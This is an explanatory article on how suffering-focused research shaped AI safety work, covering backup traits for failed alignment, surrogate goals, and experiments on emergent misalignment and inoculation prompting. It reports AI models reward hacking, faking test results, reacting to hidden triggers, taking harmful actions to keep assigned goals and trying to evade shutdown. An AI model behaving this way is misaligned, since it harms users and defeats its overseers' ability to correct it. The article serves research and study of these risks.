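Some traits on Finnveden's list, such as lacking spite (any wish to frustrate others as an end in itself) or valuing each additional unit of resources less than the last, would improve the AI's dealings with humans, other AIs or distant aliens. Others would make it more likely to treat people well. An AI with access to much of the universe would give up only a tiny fraction of its resources by leaving the solar system to humanity, so even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to give them a "small utopia".

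Finnveden argued that some AI traits may be easier to influence than others, in response to the objection that anyone who can choose an AI's character should be able to align it. For example, corrigibility may be unnatural and hard to instil, while spite might be easy to avoid. He thought the chance to influence several useful traits made the research perhaps three times as exciting, not 100 times, and that every scheme on the list would be much worse than successful alignment.

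Finnveden also worried that ordinary training would only correct behaviour in situations like the tests, whereas a backup plan has to work after people have lost control. Developers could instead train several models under different conditions, test them all and release the one with the best traits. A trait that appears without much searching may be more deeply ingrained than one that training has forced on a model. He regarded even this as a desperate measure, since a model might work out what the tests were for and fake the result.

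Stastny, then at CLR, gave further reasons to think partial influence was possible. If an AI behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later, training puts little pressure on what that goal is. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants both paperclips and other agents' misery would behave alike, so a small change to training might determine which one develops. The AI also probably uses some of the same mechanisms to pursue its real goal and to pretend to have a good one, and training on the pretence may alter those shared mechanisms. Stastny was very uncertain about which traits to aim for.

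Unlike Finnveden's list, Stastny's talk gives preventing s-risks as a motive. CLR was particularly interested in preventing spiteful and sadistic goals. Stastny recommended Finnveden's list in the talk, and CLR thanks both Finnveden and Christiano for significant input in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. According to Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden* page, Finnveden has worked at Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. Ideas and advice were therefore passing between the two sides by this time, but this doesn't show that the backup plans came from Gloor.

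The sources Finnveden did name suggest another route. He thanked Christiano for discussion and described Christiano's 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* In that post, people simulate AIs that face a decision like their own, whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have designed. If the simulated AIs cooperate, there may be a case for giving power to AIs like them. One argument for this is the Golden Rule, and another is that the people might be in such a simulation themselves and so might benefit from cooperating. Neither argument relies on a special concern with suffering.

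An older idea on the list is that an AI might have "porous" values, which distant civilisations can easily satisfy. Stastny credits this to Nick Bostrom, whose "Hail Mary" paper appeared in 2014, two years before Gloor's report. The paper proposes that builders who can't give an AI human values might have it do roughly what it expects distant civilisations to want on average, in the hope that this would be good. Bostrom was trying to save some of the value of the future, whereas Gloor wanted to avoid the worst futures. The idea that builders should plan for failure therefore had at least two sources, and the extinction-focused one is older than the first FRI report on fail-safe measures.

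Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops another trait on Finnveden's list, caring less about each further unit of resources. It proposes training AIs to prefer a modest certain payment to a gamble on a large one, and then paying them to cooperate. In its main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. If the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe, and that people are 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe even if it trusted the offer completely.

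Forethought is optimistic partly because it considers risk aversion a broad target that is easy to reward accurately. Gloor and Baumann also hoped that preventing the worst outcomes would be easier than specifying all of human values. But risk aversion is meant to prevent a rebellion, not to limit the suffering after one succeeds. Payments won't deter an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. If such an AI took over, it would have little use for most of its new resources except to protect what it already had. This resembles Gloor's worry about an AI that guards a single paperclip.

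Some of the techniques on Baumann's list of focus areas came from mainstream sources. He wrote on the Center on Long-Term Risk blog that most of the ideas weren't original and that he had only collected them and related them to s-risks. He took tripwires from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and adversarial training from Christiano. If an AI company now searches for inputs that make its model misbehave, that isn't evidence that it got the idea from suffering-focused researchers.

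### Suffering subroutines and AI welfare

Suffering-focused writers often call processes like the worker programs in Gloor's report "suffering subroutines". These processes would be parts of a larger system, and nobody would have designed them as minds. A reader commenting on CLR's preface pointed out that a civilisation spanning several galaxies could create an s-risk by using only 0.01 per cent of its resources for programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature or very realistic video games. The newsletter's writer, who had called s-risks unlikely without conflict, replied that the claim covered only the largest s-risks, which involve widespread optimisation for suffering.

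AI welfare research examines whether AI systems have experiences or interests that people ought to consider. Interest in the question has spread well beyond suffering-focused groups. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites several works from 2024 and 2025, including one from Anthropic, on the possibility that future AIs will matter morally, and treats this possibility as a reason to pay them more than the minimum. Finnveden's series for Forethought includes an article on the sentience and rights of digital minds.

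Suffering-focused groups took up the subject earlier. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation considered it very important to study whether and how to promote rights for sentient digital minds. But an earlier date and a shared subject don't show that later work drew on theirs. Showing that would take a citation or an acknowledgement like those in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper.

The two subjects also differ in whose suffering they concern. AI welfare research is mostly about the systems that companies build and people talk to. Suffering subroutines could be small processes inside those systems, or could exist only after humans had lost control. The AI in Forethought's example would cooperate for about 10 cents a day, but paying it even much more would not help a process inside it that was in pain.

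### What was lost without the suffering-focused rationale

Ideas spread furthest when people could value them without sharing their authors' ethics. This was partly deliberate, since the person who wrote CLR's preface had looked for such topics. War between AIs is bad on almost any view, whereas near misses and suffering subroutines are much harder to explain to someone who isn't already worried about s-risks. EAF left near misses and digital minds largely outside the agenda. Mainstream researchers therefore mostly saw ideas that suffering-focused researchers had already selected.

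Safe Pareto improvements show why the missing rationale can matter, because they are safe only for the players. One example in CLR's agenda is simulated conflict, in which AIs accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If the simulation is detailed enough to contain soldiers who suffer, the soldiers are harmed even though both AIs are better off. A surrogate threat likewise only has to spare what the target values. If the target doesn't care about animals, the threatener could carry out the threat by hurting animals. Baumann's example, a platinum sphere, avoided this because the sphere harmed nobody. Someone who uses the theory only to help the players has no reason to require that others be unharmed.

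A researcher's rationale also affects which mistakes matter most. Clifton warned that better knowledge of how to make credible commitments might make threats more common and more effective. Someone who wants AIs to trade more smoothly might accept that risk for the gains from trade, while someone who thinks threats may be among the largest sources of future suffering might decide not to publish a result because of the risk.

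Finnveden's list for backup plans includes both traits that would preserve some value for humanity and traits that would prevent cruelty. A developer with limited time might work only on the first kind, but an AI that leaves humanity a small utopia could still fill other galaxies with suffering worker programs. Suffering-focused researchers would probably prioritize preventing spite and sadism.

Still, the broader presentation may have helped the research develop. A national science agency would probably not have funded a paper on astronomical suffering, and the theory of surrogate goals has advanced considerably since 2017. CLR itself now introduces its agenda on safe Pareto improvements as a way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

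| Idea | Later work | Grade | Was s-risk prevention a stated motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goals | Safe Pareto improvements | Cited descent; movement of people and money | In CLR's 2019 preface; Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is a war over oil |
| Preventing conflict between AIs | Cooperative AI | Independent arrival, then movement of people and money | In CLR's preface; CLR says cooperative AI had other motives |
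| Making a failed AI less bad | Finnveden's backup plans; *Risk-Averse AIs* | Independent arrival through Bostrom and Christiano, with later exchange of people | In Stastny's talk |
| Suffering subroutines | AI welfare research | Similar subject; descent not documented | The focus is on the welfare of the AI systems themselves |
| Tripwires and adversarial training | Similar mainstream techniques | No trace of influence; Baumann borrowed them from Bostrom and Christiano | Baumann added it |
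| Backup goals and dummy goals | None of the programmes above | No trace; Gloor had lost confidence in most of his 2016 ideas by 2018 | Does not apply |

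## Experiments on trained models that bear on the fail-safe ideas

In 2019 a routine code change at OpenAI reversed a language model's goal, and researchers accidentally trained it to produce the kind of text that people had rated worst. They were testing a way to train models on human preferences and had no stated interest in s-risks. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a cosmic ray reversing an AI's goal.

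### The reversed reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2, a language model that had already learned to write ordinary English. In one task the model continued passages from books, and paid labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices how to score new text. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to maximise

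R = r − β log(π/ρ)

r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalizes drifting away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned to get high scores with gibberish.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, because it would also have rewarded the model for drifting away from English. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, which cancelled out that effect. The model kept writing natural English while it sought the lowest-scoring text.

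The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished.

The result was so extreme because the reward changes probabilities exponentially. With the penalty in place, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After the reversal, the factor is e^(−r/β). Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original model's continuations is explicit, that these score −5 while everything else scores 0, and that β is 0.5. A correctly trained model would then write explicit text about once in 22 million continuations, while a reversed one would write it 96 per cent of the time.

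In the forum thread about bugs, one participant had expected a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective to learn nothing useful. This didn't happen to GPT-2 because it could already write before it was trained on a reward. The accident also fits Yudkowsky's point about labels. The instructions told labellers to give explicit text the lowest ratings, so the model learned to produce it, even though people can imagine much worse. If the labellers had reserved those ratings for descriptions of torture, the model would presumably have written those instead.

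The accident is much weaker evidence about how likely a near miss is. A near miss requires an AI that stays in control after the error, but this model wrote a couple of dozen words at a time and could neither plan nor resist correction. Anyone who read a single sample would have noticed the fault. Ziegler and colleagues, who included Christiano, suggested a precaution modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. It would have let any labeller who saw something wrong stop the training. That would be a fail-safe in the engineering sense, but they offered it as a lesson from the accident and reported no trial of it.

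### Models that turned malicious

A model can also become hostile without a sign error. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), an overview from a US policy group, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code without telling users. The model then glorified Nazis, suggested murder as a solution to marital problems and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

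Suffering-focused researchers contributed directly to this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the original paper among its collaborations and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published follow-up work.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. Six of the paper's seven authors had a CLR affiliation. Training on control versions of each dataset, which had very similar examples but no misbehaviour, did not produce emergent misalignment. Earlier work had also found that training on insecure code causes less misalignment if the examples present the code as educational. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

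Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues' third dataset paired questions about art, music and literature with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions from the original study, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Of the three datasets, insecure code produced the most misalignment.

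The results for reward hacking are more worrying in practice, because models sometimes learn to cheat during ordinary training. Mia Taylor, who was CLR's research director for part of 2025, and her colleagues trained models on more than 1,000 examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Anthropic's alignment team later reported broad misalignment in an experimental model that had merely learned to reward-hack, as ARI noted.

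The leading explanation is that the hostile character was in the model from the start. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and how further training then brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, examples of a helper who secretly sabotages people's code are evidence that the assistant is a different sort of character. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from CLR, similarly suggests that narrow training brings out a "toxic" persona that already existed.

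In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow training, and used that activity to predict differences in how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. The prediction result shows that the starting model matters, but not that the relevant part of it is anything like a character.

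### Whether malice is closer to a near miss than indifference

Gloor described near misses as cases where builders almost succeed in giving an AI good values. Emergent misalignment has a different origin, since nobody in these experiments was trying to specify human values. But a malicious AI resembles a near miss in that its goals concern people. An indifferent AI might kill people for their resources but would gain nothing from their pain, whereas a malicious one has a reason to keep them alive and hurt them.

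The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes misaligned AIs that are indifferent to people as preferable to actively malicious ones. It lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the traits most likely to lead to s-risks, and argues that if powerful AIs had such traits, the outcome could be significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

These experiments also weaken the argument from the LessWrong debate that an AI couldn't create a hell by mistake without a very detailed description of what people value. A language model gets much of that description from human writing, and a few thousand examples of bad code can be enough to push it towards malice. MIRI's argument has a similar weak point. MIRI expects training to produce goals nobody chose, and emergent misalignment is a good example, but the behaviour was often malicious, which MIRI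 doesn't expect.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. After the training on unpopular tastes, about 84 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were still not misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to hurt people. Villains in human writing also tend to want money, power or revenge, and few want as much suffering as possible. A future that such a character controlled could be terrible but still far less bad than one that a reversed version of human values would produce.

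CLR's researchers acknowledge that character may not matter in a perfectly rational AI, whose goals, beliefs and decision theory would determine everything it did. They also acknowledge that strong training pressure might give every advanced system the same useful traits, whatever character it started with. A commenter on their essay thought current models had already moved some way from simply playing characters, because so much of their training now consists of carrying out tasks and seeing the results. Emergent misalignment is therefore fairly good evidence that malice can arise by accident in today's models, but weak evidence that it would last in a much more powerful one.

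### Asking for the bad trait in order to remove it

CLR's researchers helped develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues added an instruction asking for the flaw to each flawed training example and fine-tuned a model on the results. They then tested the model without the instruction.

Their simplest demonstration used maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers picked up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English. They think this works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, which makes the examples less surprising and puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

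They tested this explanation by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment that all three datasets otherwise caused. The models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code, so the method did not simply block all learning. A placebo instruction that described a coding assistant in similar words, but did not mention errors in the code, gave no protection.

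Inoculation also worked against a hidden trigger. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure code samples with a special marker and 6,000 secure samples without it. The model became misaligned only when the marker was present. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" greatly reduced the effect, although it neither identified the marker nor indicated which examples were bad.

The protection can fail, however. Inoculated models still showed broad misalignment when prompted with "You write insecure code", even though that prompt had not appeared in their training, and Tan and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. Later studies on CLR's research list confirm that prompts resembling the inoculation can bring the unwanted trait back, and that the method can weaken traits developers want to keep. Rewording the instruction from example to example reduced this weakening but made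 the unwanted trait more common.

A 2026 variant mixes in examples that are known to be safe, without the instruction. Safe examples making up only 5 per cent of the data, repeated until they filled a quarter of the training, were enough to reduce leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data. Another variant replaces the instruction with a removable add-on that has already learned the bad trait. It did well across nine set-ups, but with wide margins of error. Leakage matters a good deal for s-risks, because an AI that turns cruel on request does not protect anyone from a cruel operator.

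Anthropic has also studied the method and, according to CLR, found it effective against reward hacking and the resulting misalignment. CLR describes this work as partly concurrent and partly follow-up, which implies that Anthropic didn't get all of it from CLR. The report is evidence that a leading company took the method seriously in research, but it doesn't show whether any company uses it to train the models it releases.

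Whether inoculation prompting counts as a fail-safe measure is debatable. Like most alignment techniques, it is mainly meant to prevent misalignment, not to limit the damage afterwards. It would act as a fail-safe if it made a misaligned AI less malicious, which is the aim of the backup plans that Finnveden and Stastny discussed. Tan and colleagues measured misaligned answers as a whole, so their results can't show whether the remaining misalignment was less malicious.

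### Measuring spite and threats

Little research directly examines spite in language models. CLR had not yet published its own experiments on the subject when it reviewed its work in 2025. The closest published evidence comes from games that economists designed to study people.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents contributed tokens to a common pool and could then pay to punish each other. When humans played, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. When the agents played, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

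Some agents mostly punished the players who had given the most, but this apparently spiteful pattern changed direction between models of different sizes and shifted when the researchers reworded the instructions. A stable taste for hurting others should be more consistent. The agents also showed almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12.

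*Outraged AI* (2025) concerns punitiveness, another trait on CLR's list. In its game, one player divides 30 points, and an observer with 10 points can spend up to 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Emotion influenced the models' enforcement of fairness more than cost did. An AI that punishes with little regard for its own losses could make a conflict between AIs much worse, although this behavior is not spite, since people usually admire those who punish unfairness at their own expense.

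Tests of threats and blackmail mostly measure whether a model will do harm as a means to a goal. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choices between losing an assigned goal and doing something harmful to keep it. The model favoured harm more when it judged the goal more important, and less when it judged the harm more severe. Together, these judgements explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. A spiteful model would favour harm more as its severity increased, because it would count the harm as a benefit.

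Jaipersaud and Creager also showed how a low rate of harmful behaviour can mislead. The rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision, by either doing the harm or refusing, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it does the harm. A model could have a rate of 2 per cent because it always reaches a decision and chooses harm once in 50 times, or because it reaches a decision in only 4 per cent of runs and chooses harm in half of them. In simulated office tasks, the low rates came mostly from runs without a decision, so a more capable version of the same model might do much more harm. The study covers only one model, which was old by late 2026.

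Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Inter-Agent Influence* that they knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. Several of them work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with money from CLR's Swiss affiliate. They found coercion harder to elicit than persuasion or deception. When agents negotiated over meeting times, failed talks largely offset the gains from coercion. The researchers had told the agents to use coercion, so the results measure the agents' ability to coerce, not their tendency to do so unprompted.

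War games have a similar limitation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models manage simulated nuclear crises with 30 possible steps, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The most serious nuclear threats carry full weight only after one side has used a smaller nuclear weapon. A model that carries out a threat under these rules may just be playing the game well.

### A test of surrogate goals

The experiments on threats show a danger that surrogate goals were meant to reduce. The only direct test of such a measure in language models seems to be *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Clifton and Conitzer. CLR funded Sondej's work and paid any computing costs not covered by OpenAI's credits and Anthropic's free access to its models.

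The team had GPT-4 generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each of the 101 final scenarios has an ordinary version and a surrogate version of a threat. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The AI should be exactly as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it was to the ordinary one before it had a surrogate goal.

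The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model on suitable responses. In the third, the model worked in separate steps, first deciding whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewriting any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responding to the rewritten version with no memory of the original. The fourth method was the same except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

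They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. The comparison needs a correction for chance, because even if a model gives in to each threat half the time, two sets of 20 responses will typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

The researchers also checked for side effects, including in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste effort in these cases, for example by trying to save banknotes from being burned in an art installation.

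| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method worked best overall and had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at some of those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

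The method depends on the model that makes the decision not knowing that the threat is a surrogate. The researchers worried that a model that knew this would be less willing to give in, because it would realise that nothing bad would happen to the user. The surrogate goal is therefore in the surrounding program more than in the model. This avoids having to persuade an AI to keep a goal it has reason to drop, but only while the AI can't change the program or work out what it is doing.

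The set-up was favourable in other ways. Some models initially refused to give in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to correct both. They also allowed the AI only to give in or refuse. A real business might instead run advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

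The experiment's largest gap is that it had no threatener choosing which threat to make. A surrogate goal helps only if a threatener believes the goal is real and switches to the harmless target. The experiment shows that a model can respond as the theory requires, but not that this would deflect threats.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a backup goal or a dummy goal. Even the evidence on surrogate goals comes from models that were old when the paper came out in April 2026, as the team had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier. Newer models may understand a surrogate goal without the three separate steps, but may also be better at recognising that they can safely ignore the threat.
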